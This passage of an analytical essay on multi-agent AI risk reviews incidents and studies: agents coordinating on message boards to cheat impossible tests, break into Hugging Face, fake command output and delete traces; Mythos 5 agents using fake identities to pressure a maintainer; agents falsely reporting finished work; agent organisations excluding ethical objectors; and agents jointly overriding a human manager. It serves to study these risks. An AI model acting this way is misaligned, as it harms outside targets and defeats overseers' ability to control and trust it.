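OpenAI has a better argument about safeguards. It ran ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous requests from customers, to measure what the models could do. In later preliminary tests, adding the instructions and software that customers get made the models over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems. This is a strong reason not to expect the same behaviour from ordinary customers' agents. But the reduction may be smaller for groups, because one agent can start a message board that a thousand others can find.

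Outsiders have since confirmed parts of the story without relying on OpenAI's records. The agents had left code on public websites, and Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reconstructs more than 80,000 pieces of it. Hugging Face confirmed that these pieces match its own findings. The code shows that agents ignored warnings that the data they were taking was sensitive, searched Hugging Face's internal chat and tried to delete traces of their work.

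The attempted deletions are interesting because METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. Public code can't show whether these agents wanted to, since it records what they did and not why. The two sources together are still much stronger than either alone, because METR had the agents' reasoning but depended on OpenAI for access, while anyone can download and check the public code.

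### Mythos 5 and the open-source maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In one hacking challenge, agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

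AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. As at OpenAI, the task may have pushed the agents towards this behaviour. Cyber Daily reports that the challenge was misconfigured and had no apparent solution. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AISI accepts that its design partly enabled the behaviour.

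AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often, which largely rules out the most innocent explanation, that it attacked because it thought nobody was real. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so asking a model about its values is a poor substitute for watching what it does. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become better behaved or just better at spotting a test.

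A replay like this lets AISI change one condition and see what happens, which isn't possible in the Hugging Face investigation. However, the case is weak evidence about groups, because a single agent could have pressured one maintainer without help. Replaying the scenario with and without the accounts that copies had created for one another would show how much those accounts mattered.

### Provoking failures on purpose

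Researchers can also set up a live test and try to make agents fail. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, a chat server, file storage and a memory that lasted between conversations. Some researchers behaved like normal users and others like attackers. The agents obeyed strangers, gave away private information and passed unsafe habits on to one another. Some agents also reported that they had finished jobs when they hadn't.

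These agents used real tools and faced people who could improvise, so the study is closer to ordinary use than a toy game is. But the researchers staged the test to look for failures and wrote up the most instructive ones, so the study can't show how often agents fail when nobody provokes them.

The GTG-1002 spying campaign differs from all of these, because there people deliberately directed copies of a model against real targets.

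### What the incidents establish about multi-agent security

Hammond and colleagues could cite only experiments for this category, but real incidents have since occurred. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents can attack an outside company together without a human organiser.

The incident also shows why securing each agent separately isn't enough. OpenAI had put every agent in its own closed environment, but the agents found one another through a service they all shared. They often understood at once messages that would have puzzled a human. METR suggests that this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, a company that runs many copies of one model should expect them to understand one another's messages more easily than its monitors do.

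It is less certain whether the attack needed a group. METR thinks the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably couldn't have reached alone. Some of the agents' experiments made sense only in a group, because an agent that ends its own run to learn something can't use the answer. But the group never achieved its main goal of fooling the grader, and METR can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. One agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, though it was looking for credentials because of a request on the board. The group clearly made the attack much larger, but a capable agent working alone might still have started one.

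None of these cases gives a rate for agents in ordinary use. AISI's rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) applies to one faulty challenge with safety filters off. The Hugging Face figures can't be treated as 1,200 independent observations because the agents influenced one another.

Searching a very large number of records doesn't show how often agents cause such incidents in ordinary use. After Claude models broke into real systems in four tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. It found no other cases as severe. Four incidents in 9.2 million transcripts is about one in 2.3 million, but all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where the rate must have been far higher. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its own past transcripts in a similar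 search. Those transcripts also came from tests, so they don't show how agents behave at work in ordinary companies.

The number of known incidents is probably also lower than the actual number. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only after the victim had gone public, and outsiders revealed the posts on the German wiki. None of the investigations has counted how many deployed agents could reach one another, or how many used that ability for something their owners had forbidden.

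## Whether groups fail in ways their members would not

A group of agents attacked Hugging Face, but that doesn't prove that being in a group caused the attack. A sceptic could argue that each agent was ready to misbehave and that contact just let hundreds of them do it in one place. Much of the classification depends on that argument being wrong, including emergent agency, the idea that a group can have abilities or goals that none of its members has.

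### Measuring what contact adds

The interaction effect is the group's outcome minus the outcome that the same agents would reach without contact, at the same cost. Suppose five agents check a long contract for errors. They share notes, spend $50 on computing and find 30 errors. Working separately, the same agents spend $30 and find 18 distinct errors in total. Contact seems to help them find 12 more errors, but they also spent $20 more. If they would have found 27 errors separately with the full $50, the interaction effect is only 3. It would be −5 if the agents in contact had trusted one another's careless checks and found only 22 errors.

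Experimenters often compare a group with a single agent. This helps a company decide whether to use a group, but it doesn't isolate the effect of contact between agents, because a single agent usually has all the information and does the whole job, while each member of a group has only part of the information and does only part of the job.

### Finding bugs and pooling facts

In Anthropic's bug-finding study, coordinating agents found about three times as many flaws per token as independent agents did (tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write). The 45 coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, a ratio of nearly thirteen to one, but the coordinating agents also used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the others. That is about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the coordinating agents and 310,000 for the independent ones.

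The swarm's lead shrinks again when only flaws in the core code are counted. The independent agents had to stay in that code, while the swarm found only about half of its flaws there. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable within the core code. Counting all the swarm's tokens, including those it used elsewhere, gives roughly 200,000 per core flaw, so it may have kept a modest lead. But the figures seem to come from one run of each method, so a lead of that size could be luck.

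Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the swarm missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. The two methods evidently complement each other, but communication between agents may not be the reason. The swarm's agents could choose where to search, whereas Anthropic told the independent agents where to look. A better control would be 45 agents that could choose where to search but could not communicate. They might do badly, since copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and could all search the same files. In that case, communication would mainly help by preventing duplicate work, and a human manager could get much of that benefit by giving each agent a different folder.

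Anderson thinks real attacks gain more from coordination than this test suggests. Many agents working at once can do more before the defenders respond, so two attacks that use the same number of tokens aren't equally useful to an attacker who is short of time if one takes longer. An agent that finds one kind of weakness can also ask the others to look for it in their own sections, which might help the group chain weaknesses. This is plausible, but the bug-finding study didn't test it, because its agents didn't depend on one another's work.

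In hidden-profile tasks, each agent holds facts that the others lack. In Anthropic's version, a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, while groups of every model except Mythos 5 usually chose wrongly. This comparison doesn't show that groups do worse than their members would alone, because no member had all the facts. A member working alone would have seen mostly facts that favoured the wrong option, and would probably have chosen it.

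A strict test therefore compares the members' choices before and after they talk. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, discussion raised accuracy a lot in groups of three but hardly at all in groups of seven. Discussion didn't make the agents worse on average, but it helped less than it should have, which still matters to a company that splits its files among several agents.

### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

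Better evidence of harm comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents built on the same model. In ten, a consultancy had to write a plan for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. These ten tasks were each based on a case in which a US regulator accused a company of breaking the law. The bank task came from the case of Countrywide Financial, which agreed to a settlement over discriminatory lending.

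The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles that would get many views, using data in which false stories were more popular. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better for the business than single agents but worse on ethics. A language model rated the consultancy plans against the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of that gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the plans also found a gap, though a somewhat smaller one than the model found for the same plans.

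Shen and colleagues traced much of the problem to how the organisations divided the work. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, contributed without considering them. The agents with narrow jobs ignored emails from the worried agents, then stopped including them in the conversation. In one run of the news task, an agent designed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the plan anyway.

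Some of these failures can occur without the agents interacting. Suppose an agent working alone refuses a job 80% of the time. If ten such agents each decide independently, at least one will accept about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). An organisation that gives the job to any willing agent will therefore refuse much less often than a single agent would, even if the agents never influence each other. If agents ignore ethics when given narrow jobs, a tester could also discover this by giving one agent a narrow job.

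The exclusion of objectors is a good example of a failure that depends on the group, and it is harder to find by testing agents individually. An agent that objects to a harmful plan would pass such a test, but its objection achieves nothing if the other agents stop writing to it.

Shen and colleagues let the single programmer run for more iterations because it had a larger job, and told the single consultant to imagine a discussion among the consultancy's staff, but neither step guarantees that the single agent put in as much effort as the organisation. This weakens the comparison, because an organisation may find more profitable ideas, some of them harmful, simply by working longer on a plan. A fairer comparison would use a single agent that wrote ten plans and submitted the most profitable one.

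The result also depends on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5 and measured how far the organisations fell below single agents on an ethics scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy plans | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and organisations in two kinds of task. On the news task, single agents and organisations using the newer model were more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Sonnet 4 had large gaps, like Opus 4.1, while the two GPT models had no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics with or without colleagues, and GPT-5 mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

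In the consultancy, Shen and colleagues tried 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and some with none, and the gap didn't depend strongly on the arrangement. The choice of model seems to matter more. Some organisations of agents clearly behave worse than the same model alone, but this doesn't hold for groups in general. Both Opus models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

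### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows why an agent might choose to be corrigible. Suppose it has a plan that is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 5 if a person who knows whether the plan is good will allow it only if it is. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore benefits from asking. The benefit shrinks if the person makes mistakes, and an agent that is confident enough in its plan will then go ahead without permission.

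Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group. Hammond is also the first author of the risk classification. In the paper's main example, one marketing manager oversees two agents that each control an advertising campaign. Each agent can launch its ad without permission, wait for the manager's decision or scrap the ad. If both ads run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%.

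Each agent expects its own ad to earn 0.48 and the other ad to lose 0.48, though it is unsure about both. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes picks a worse option. The table gives the profit that agent 1 expects for the firm.

| Agent 1's choice | If agent 2 launches | If agent 2 waits | If agent 2 scraps its ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
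| Scrap its ad | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its ad, agent 1 does best by waiting, so it would pass a test if tested alone. If agent 2 launches or waits, agent 1 does better by launching, because waiting would let the manager run only the other ad, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 waited, but it knows agent 1 will launch, so it launches too. Both agents override the manager, although each would have waited if the other had been switched off. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

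The proof refutes the claim that corrigible agents must form a corrigible group, but how worrying this is depends on the assumptions. The example uses agents that are already close to disobeying. In this set-up, an agent working alone waits if it expects its own ad to gain or lose no more than 0.5, and without the other agent, agent 1 prefers waiting by only 0.01. By the same formulas, agents that expected to gain 0.1 from their own ad and lose 0.1 from the other agent's would still wait, even if the other agent launched.

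The result also depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always picked the most profitable option, waiting would never be worse than launching. The agents also choose at the same time, can't communicate, and know each other's beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues accept that communication could make the problem better or worse, and it has done both in other cases. In Anthropic's turf war, many agents asked for a human decision once they understood one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used their contact with one another to evade people's rules.

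Corrigibility does carry over to a group when the agents' actions don't affect one another's value. If running both ads earned the sum of what each would earn alone, any number of agents that wait alone would also wait together. But this result is fragile. Suppose running both ads brings in an extra 0.15. An agent that expected 0.4 from its own ad now expects to add 0.55 when the other ad is running, which is over the limit of 0.5, so it launches. Agrawal and colleagues tried several other ways of combining the payoffs and concluded that such failures are the norm, in the sense that some agents fail under most payoff rules, not that most agents fail.

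Their definition of a corrigible group is also strict. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' cyber-defence systems. If both systems wait for humans, each side gets a payoff of 6, and if both act, each gets 3. Both outcomes are stable, because a system that waits while the other acts gets only 2. The definition counts this pair as incorrigible because the bad outcome is possible, even if the systems would nearly always settle on the good one. They offer this example only as an illustration.

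All of these agents wait for permission only when they expect to gain from it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design in which obedience always takes priority over the task, and extends its guarantee to agents that create other agents. An agent built that way should be harder to tempt into acting without permission, because a rival's move changes the value of the task but not the order of the agent's priorities. It is unclear which design today's language models resemble more, but researchers could find out by giving two of them the advertising problem.

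### New abilities, but whose goals?

The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of emergent abilities than of emergent goals. The agents were trying to find out how OpenAI's scoring program worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. Some agents therefore left behind scripts that would run when something read the answer file and post a report to the message board. According to METR, one of these scripts revealed the beginning of the command that started the scoring program, and later agents used this to improve their own scripts. An isolated agent could have written the same script, but it would have stopped before there was a report to read.

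The agents' faking of their own records is a less clear case. At least three agents seem to have worked out how to fake a command's output before anyone shared a method widely, so a lone agent could take that step. One of those agents' records ends about 22 seconds later, probably because the agent had crashed its own system. Another agent then posted a reusable method for adding false text to a command's output. Within two days, other agents announced better versions, including one that could replace the command entirely. Sharing clearly spread the technique, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how far a persistent lone agent would have got.

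METR judged that even very long-lived single agents probably couldn't have matched the group. That judgement is therefore reasonable for experiments that end an agent's run, but less certain for the rest. It also covers only the group's abilities, not its goals. The agents were often already trying to cheat before they found the message board, because their tasks were impossible, and attacking Hugging Face was a way to do so.

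Anderson distinguishes two ways a group might be less aligned than its members. Contact might make each member behave worse, or the group as a whole might behave worse even if no member changes. There is some evidence that contact changed members. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the reluctant agent mentioned a gut feeling against running the experiment but concluded that "continuity and fairness says go". METR isn't sure whether it ran the experiment.

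An agent working alone would have had no reason to consider such a sacrifice. The sacrifice still served an aim the agents already shared, passing impossible tasks, but being in a group changed whose success they worked toward. METR found little sign of agents free-riding on the others' work, as agents that cared only about their own scores might have done. OpenAI had trained its agents for teamwork, so their willingness to help could be an individual trait that appeared only when there were peers to help.

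It is also unclear whether the agents persisted as a group. OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents had built new ones by 8 July. But the agent that founded the main board didn't know about another board that had opened five hours earlier. Similar agents with similar problems had found the same solution separately, as a single-agent explanation would predict.

An emergent goal would be one that a group pursues but its members don't have when they work alone. The closest laboratory result so far is the harmless group bias in the letter-picking game, which falls far short of a group making plans.

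A developer could test the single-agent explanation by giving one agent an impossible task and a message board on which every other participant is a script. If the agent joins the cheating and volunteers for sacrifices as readily as it does with live agents, ordinary single-agent tests can detect the trait, although they would miss what a thousand such agents could do together. If it does so only with live agents, testing it alone would give false reassurance. But this second result would show only that contact with other agents changes an agent's behaviour. To show that a group had a goal of its own, researchers would have to find an aim that the group kept pursuing after they replaced its members with newcomers that didn't already share it.

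## Commitment and group ambition: risks that rest mostly on argument

For most of the categories so far, researchers have at least one experiment or incident to debate. Four claims have much less direct evidence from frontier agents: that agents will extort one another, that they will commit themselves by mistake to disastrous positions, that automated retaliation will turn false alarms into real conflicts, and that rogue groups will drift towards more ambitious goals. The first three belong to the risk factor of commitment and trust, and the fourth concerns emergent agency. Evidence on the first three is thin partly because, as Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025, agents with the power to commit themselves were not yet widespread.

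In their sense, an agent commits itself when it ensures that it can't back out or would lose something by doing so. The commitment is credible if others believe the agent will follow through.

### Promises that nothing enforces

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether language models keep promises they are free to break. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models saw every player's public promise and then chose an action in private, with no penalty for breaking their word. The paper concludes that frontier models easily break promises for self-interest. But the researchers wrote the promises, and a model that breaks a promise written for it might still keep one it made itself.

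How often models break commitments also depends heavily on the game and can change between rounds. *When Agents Lie* (2026) followed groups of agents for ten rounds. Agents built on Llama broke about 98% of their commitments in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but about 10% in a game about a shared resource. GPT agents in a public-goods game, where everyone gains if everyone contributes, broke 97% of their commitments in the first round and 5% in the last. A single figure for a model's trustworthiness would therefore mean little.

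Training can make agents less trustworthy. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), researchers trained agents to get better deals when bargaining with incomplete information. The agents became stronger bargainers but less honest. When they trained both sides together, the outcomes favoured the seller, and the two sides gained less in total than untrained agents had.

There is now evidence that agents mistrust each other, at least in toy games. We know much less about what agents do when their promises and threats are binding.

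### Why an agent would tie its own hands

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would now cost the buyer $24,000, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows this must accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gets a better price by giving up the freedom to pay more.

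The tactic fails if both sides use it at once. Schelling imagines people who bargain by letter, where signing an offer makes it final. If the buyer signs at $16,000 while the seller's signed demand for $19,000 is already in the post, there is no sale, although both would have preferred any price in between.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) applied this reasoning to AI. Clifton expects advanced AI to change how well agents can make credible commitments, modify themselves and predict one another. More powerful agents may also lose far more when bargaining fails. The agent that commits first has the advantage, so each has a reason to hurry, which leads to a commitment race.

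Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains why intelligence might not prevent such a race. An agent would make wiser commitments if it first learned more about its rivals, but a rival may commit while the agent is learning. For example, two AI systems might each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently, then meet years later and find that they have committed themselves to war. Kokotajlo calls these claims "weakly held" and isn't certain that the problem is big.

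Kokotajlo also thinks AI systems will find it easier than people do to make devastating commitments, because they can change their own code. But an agent or its owner could later change the code back, so a rival has little reason to take the commitment seriously. Schelling noticed a similar weakness in the house example, where the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. An agent therefore needs a way to prove that nobody can undo its commitment, which is much harder than editing its code.

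Making agents more transparent could help or hurt. Clifton points out that a country that watches its rival closely will probably notice a doomsday device under construction. But a driver playing chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 reply, argues that a superintelligent AI could find a way out of commitment races, though it accepts that two sides may commit before either sees the other's commitment. A waiting period would prevent some of these conflicts. If every commitment stayed reversible for an hour after it was announced, two agents would have time to notice that their positions were incompatible. However, each might then wait for the other to withdraw.

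Current models already reason about commitment. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, Claude did so explicitly in 85% of games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, which built its credibility. But no model could bind itself to do what it announced.

### A game of Chicken

Clifton models a commitment race as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose instead that two companies' scheduling agents want the same loading bay at nine o'clock. Each can yield or stand firm, and if both stand firm their lorries block each other all day. With Clifton's payoffs, an agent's result depends on both choices:

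| This agent's choice | The other yields | The other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 | −1 |
| Stand firm | 1 | −10 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which one agent stands firm and the other yields. In a third, both agents choose at random. An agent will do this only if yielding and standing firm are worth the same to it. Call the chance that the other agent stands firm *q*:

- Yielding is worth 0 × (1 − *q*) − 1 × *q* = −*q*.
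- Standing firm is worth 1 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q* = 1 − 11*q*.
- The two are equal when −*q* = 1 − 11*q*, so *q* = 0.1.

Each agent therefore stands firm 10% of the time, and they collide 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Each loses 0.1 on average.

In this equilibrium, worse collisions are also much rarer. If the loss from a collision were 100 instead of 10, each agent would stand firm 1% of the time, and they would collide once in 10,000 games instead of once in 100.

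Now suppose that each agent can bind itself, and stands firm only when it believes it committed first. If these beliefs were always right, the agents would never collide, because only one can be first. But if messages arrive late and each agent independently has a 0.2 probability of believing it was first, they collide 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and each loses 0.4 on average. If the crash cost rises to 100, the collision rate stays at 4% unless the agents start to check their beliefs more carefully. Mistaken beliefs about who committed first could therefore remove the caution that normally makes the worst crashes rare.

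Agents that understood how unreliable their beliefs were would not behave this way. If the other agent has a 20% chance of standing firm, standing firm is worth −1.2 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10) and yielding is worth −0.2, so an agent that knows this yields. The 4% figure applies only if the agents are overconfident or have already made commitments they can't back out of.

The mathematical part of the argument is sound. Given the payoffs, the random equilibrium has a 1% collision rate, and two independent beliefs with probability 0.2 coincide 4% of the time. The other premises are empirical:

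- Real disputes have payoffs like these, with a crash much worse than yielding.
- Agents can bind themselves so firmly that neither they nor their owners can reverse it in time.
- Agents often wrongly believe that they committed first, and act on the belief.
- Their mistakes are independent. If a slow message service misled both agents at the same moments, they would collide 20% of the time.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models act on such beliefs. The researchers gave 15 models 379 high-stakes versions of Chicken, with each model playing against itself. On average, the models reached the best joint outcome 77% of the time, ranging from 36% for Qwen3 8B to 92% for Claude Opus 4.5. They then told six models about supposed agreements. When told that the other side would swerve, models often went straight. Mutual crashes rose from 6% to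 38% with a supposedly binding contract and to 26% with a non-binding message.

This supports the premise that models stand firm when they expect the other side to yield. It doesn't show how often agents would form a false expectation on their own, because the prompt supplied it. The contract was also only text in the prompt, so nothing enforced it. Each model chose once, without being able to check what the other was doing. Across all the benchmark's games, contracts improved outcomes by only 3 percentage points, while a trusted mediator that advised both sides improved them by 31. A mediator can tell one side to yield, which may prevent a collision without a binding commitment.

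*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested talk in repeated games, including one with the same ranking of outcomes as Chicken. Agents could send each other non-binding messages before they moved, which the paper distinguishes from commitment. The penalty for a crash was also small in that game, where an agent scored 0 for a collision and 1 for yielding to a firm opponent. By the same method as above, agents in the random equilibrium would collide about 44% of the time. Even a high crash rate there would be weak evidence about disputes in which a crash is ruinous.

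The Claude agents that agreed to truces in Anthropic's turf war could do so because nothing bound them to keep fighting. A better test would give agents a device that removes their ability to back down, then raise the penalty for a collision tenfold. If the agents checked for rival commitments before using the device, and collisions became much rarer as the penalty rose, that would count against the claim about mistaken commitments. If collisions stayed about as common, that would be the first good evidence for the claim.

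### Extortion between agents

An extortionist threatens to harm a victim unless they make a concession, even though carrying out the threat would gain the extortionist nothing. Suppose a firm demands $500 from a restaurant and threatens to spend $100 on spreading rumours that would cost the restaurant $2,000. If the restaurant refuses, spreading the rumours would lose the firm $100 and gain it nothing. The restaurant should therefore ignore the threat unless the firm has committed itself to carrying it out or wants a reputation for carrying out threats. If AI agents could easily commit themselves in this way, more of these threats would be credible.

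Frontier agents have threatened other agents in at least one simulated business. Anderson cites the Claude agents in Vending Bench Arena, which threatened their rivals. But Hammond and colleagues think that commitment devices would make extortion more common and more profitable, and the vending agents had no such devices.

The most direct study tests only how models respond to threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats about as readily as to harmful ones. One such pointless threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

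If current agents behaved this way, anyone could exploit them without a commitment device. But the models tested are from the era of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers also changed the instructions to get more varied answers and discourage surrender to pointless threats, so their later results don't show how models respond by default. The threats came from a script, so a developer could find this weakness by testing a single agent.

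The researchers were mainly testing a remedy called a surrogate goal. The victim's agent learns to respond to a threat to burn $100 of the extortionist's own money as it would to a threat to spend $100 on an attack. The extortionist can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the extortionist follows through, the victim loses nothing.

Fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 treat threats to burn money and ordinary threats about equally. So did a three-step method that detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat and answers that in a fresh context. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Both worked much better than describing the goal in a prompt. But the new goal protects the victim only if the extortionist believes the agent really has it.

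Researchers could test the main claim by having current agents bargain over many rounds, under instructions that don't mention threats. Half of the agents would get a device that verifiably carries out conditional threats. If the agents with the device made no more threats than the others, or if their threats won no extra concessions, the case for worrying about extortion would be much weaker.

### Dead hands and false alarms

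The best-known example of automated retaliation is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders. Hammond and colleagues describe it as automatic and largely irrevocable, though accounts differ on how automatic it was. Its logic follows Schelling's observation that a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. An enemy certain of retaliation has no reason to attack, so the system should never have to launch.

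Perimeter shows that a government may accept a frightening loss of control for the sake of deterrence, but not how often such systems fail. It is also a limited analogy for interacting agents, because it was one country's system rather than two programs that could trigger each other.

Hammond and colleagues pair it with a 2003 accident in which an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted its judgement. This is good evidence that people can defer to a machine when it is wrong. But the system hadn't committed itself to a threat, and its operators could have stopped it, so the accident is more an argument against relying on a rushed human check than evidence about binding commitments.

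False alarms matter more when two automated systems face each other. Suppose a company's security agent checks for attacks once a minute and wrongly detects one in every million checks. It makes 525,600 checks a year, so it has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in that time. If a second company has a similar agent, and each agent treats the other's retaliation as an attack, a false alarm on either side starts a fight. The chance of a fight within a year is then about 65%, if the two agents' errors are independent.

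Requiring a person to confirm each alarm could stop the fight, but it might also make the threat less believable. Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives owners a reason to remove that safeguard. The reason seems weak in many commercial disputes, because a company can sue or cancel a contract later. It is stronger where an attack could destroy the victim's ability to respond.

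Language-model agents might also do better than a fixed trigger, because they can consider whether an alarm makes sense. Researchers could test this by giving pairs of agents the authority to block each other's systems and sending them occasional false alarms. If the agents usually asked for confirmation, and few alarms led both sides to retaliate, that would be evidence against the claimed risk. The test should include agents that can write their own retaliation scripts, because a script would respond to a false alarm automatically.

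### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of agents acting against their developers' wishes will tend to have more ambitious goals than the individual agents that form them. The argument has three parts: formation, drift and selection.

Agents with ambitious goals are more likely to start groups. They need more computing power, permissions and help, so they are more likely to fail alone and look for allies. Suppose 10 agents in a population of 1,000 have ambitious goals. If half of them look for allies but only 1% of the other 990 do, about a third of the agents looking for allies will be ambitious, compared with 1% of the population.

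The Hugging Face agents only partly fit Anderson's argument. Most seem to have looked for one another after getting stuck, as it predicts, but they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were too ambitious. If impossible tasks led 20% of the modest agents in the example to look for allies, only about 2.5% of the agents looking for allies would be ambitious. Anderson expects ambitious goals to matter more as models improve, because capable agents will rarely get stuck on modest ones. That seems reasonable for hard tasks, but greater capability doesn't help with impossible ones.

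Once a group exists, its goals may drift. If members occasionally acquire new goals, ambitious goals should spread further because they give members more reason to win over others. Anderson calls this part more speculative and concedes that the Hugging Face group kept its modest goal of getting answers to a test. But its methods became far more ambitious, and it ended up attacking another company. This suggests that a group can become much more dangerous without its goals changing.

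In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, harmless ideas spread more widely than harmful ones such as AI supremacy, which counts against the view that ambitious goals are more persuasive. But each idea had an agent with instructions to spread it, so the experiments don't show whether agents with ambitious goals would try harder to spread those goals without being told to.

If monitoring or routine clean-ups remove some groups, selection will tend to leave groups that are more persistent and better hidden. Anderson infers that the survivors will also be more ambitious. This inference is weak because a group can pursue a modest goal very persistently, as the Hugging Face agents did for days.

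Anderson cites the agents' re-establishing a message board after OpenAI unknowingly cleared the original as an example of selection. But selection requires something to survive and pass on its traits, and similar agents seem to have started boards independently. Training data could link generations if later models learn from records of the incident. Anderson expects that effect to be small, though repeated incidents could strengthen it.

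OpenAI could test the claim about drift with its existing records by sorting the proposals on the message board by ambition and counting how many agents took up each one. If proposals that went beyond the test attracted fewer followers than modest ones, even when agents promoted them just as hard, that would count against drift. To test formation and selection, researchers could run a mixed population of agents in a simulated environment for several weeks and delete some of the groups at random. If ambitious agents started no more groups than the others, and the surviving groups' goals were no more ambitious than their founders' had been, Anderson's argument would have failed in the conditions where it should be easiest to confirm.

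## Showing that a laboratory result holds for deployed agents

Suppose researchers find that purchasing agents with a shared budget hide some of their spending from one another in 20% of runs. A company that uses similar agents wants to know whether its agents will do the same. One experiment isn't enough to answer this, because the prompt, the model, the artificial setting or chance could explain the result. Researchers can check these explanations one at a time, starting with the easiest to test.

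| Test | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the prompt in neutral words | The instructions invited the behaviour |
| Change the model, then mix models from several developers | Only one model does this, or only groups of copies |
| Check whether the agents think they are in a test | They behave differently for an examiner |
| Remove contact between the agents | Each agent would have done the same alone |
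| Add realistic detail step by step | The behaviour depends on a missing safeguard or a simplified task |
| Predict the result in a new setting, then check | The researchers fitted their explanation to results they already had |
| Compare with logs from real use | The simulation differs from reality in a way nobody thought of |

A result that fails one of these tests may still matter. For example, if only one developer's model hides spending, that developer's customers need to know about it.

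### Wording and models

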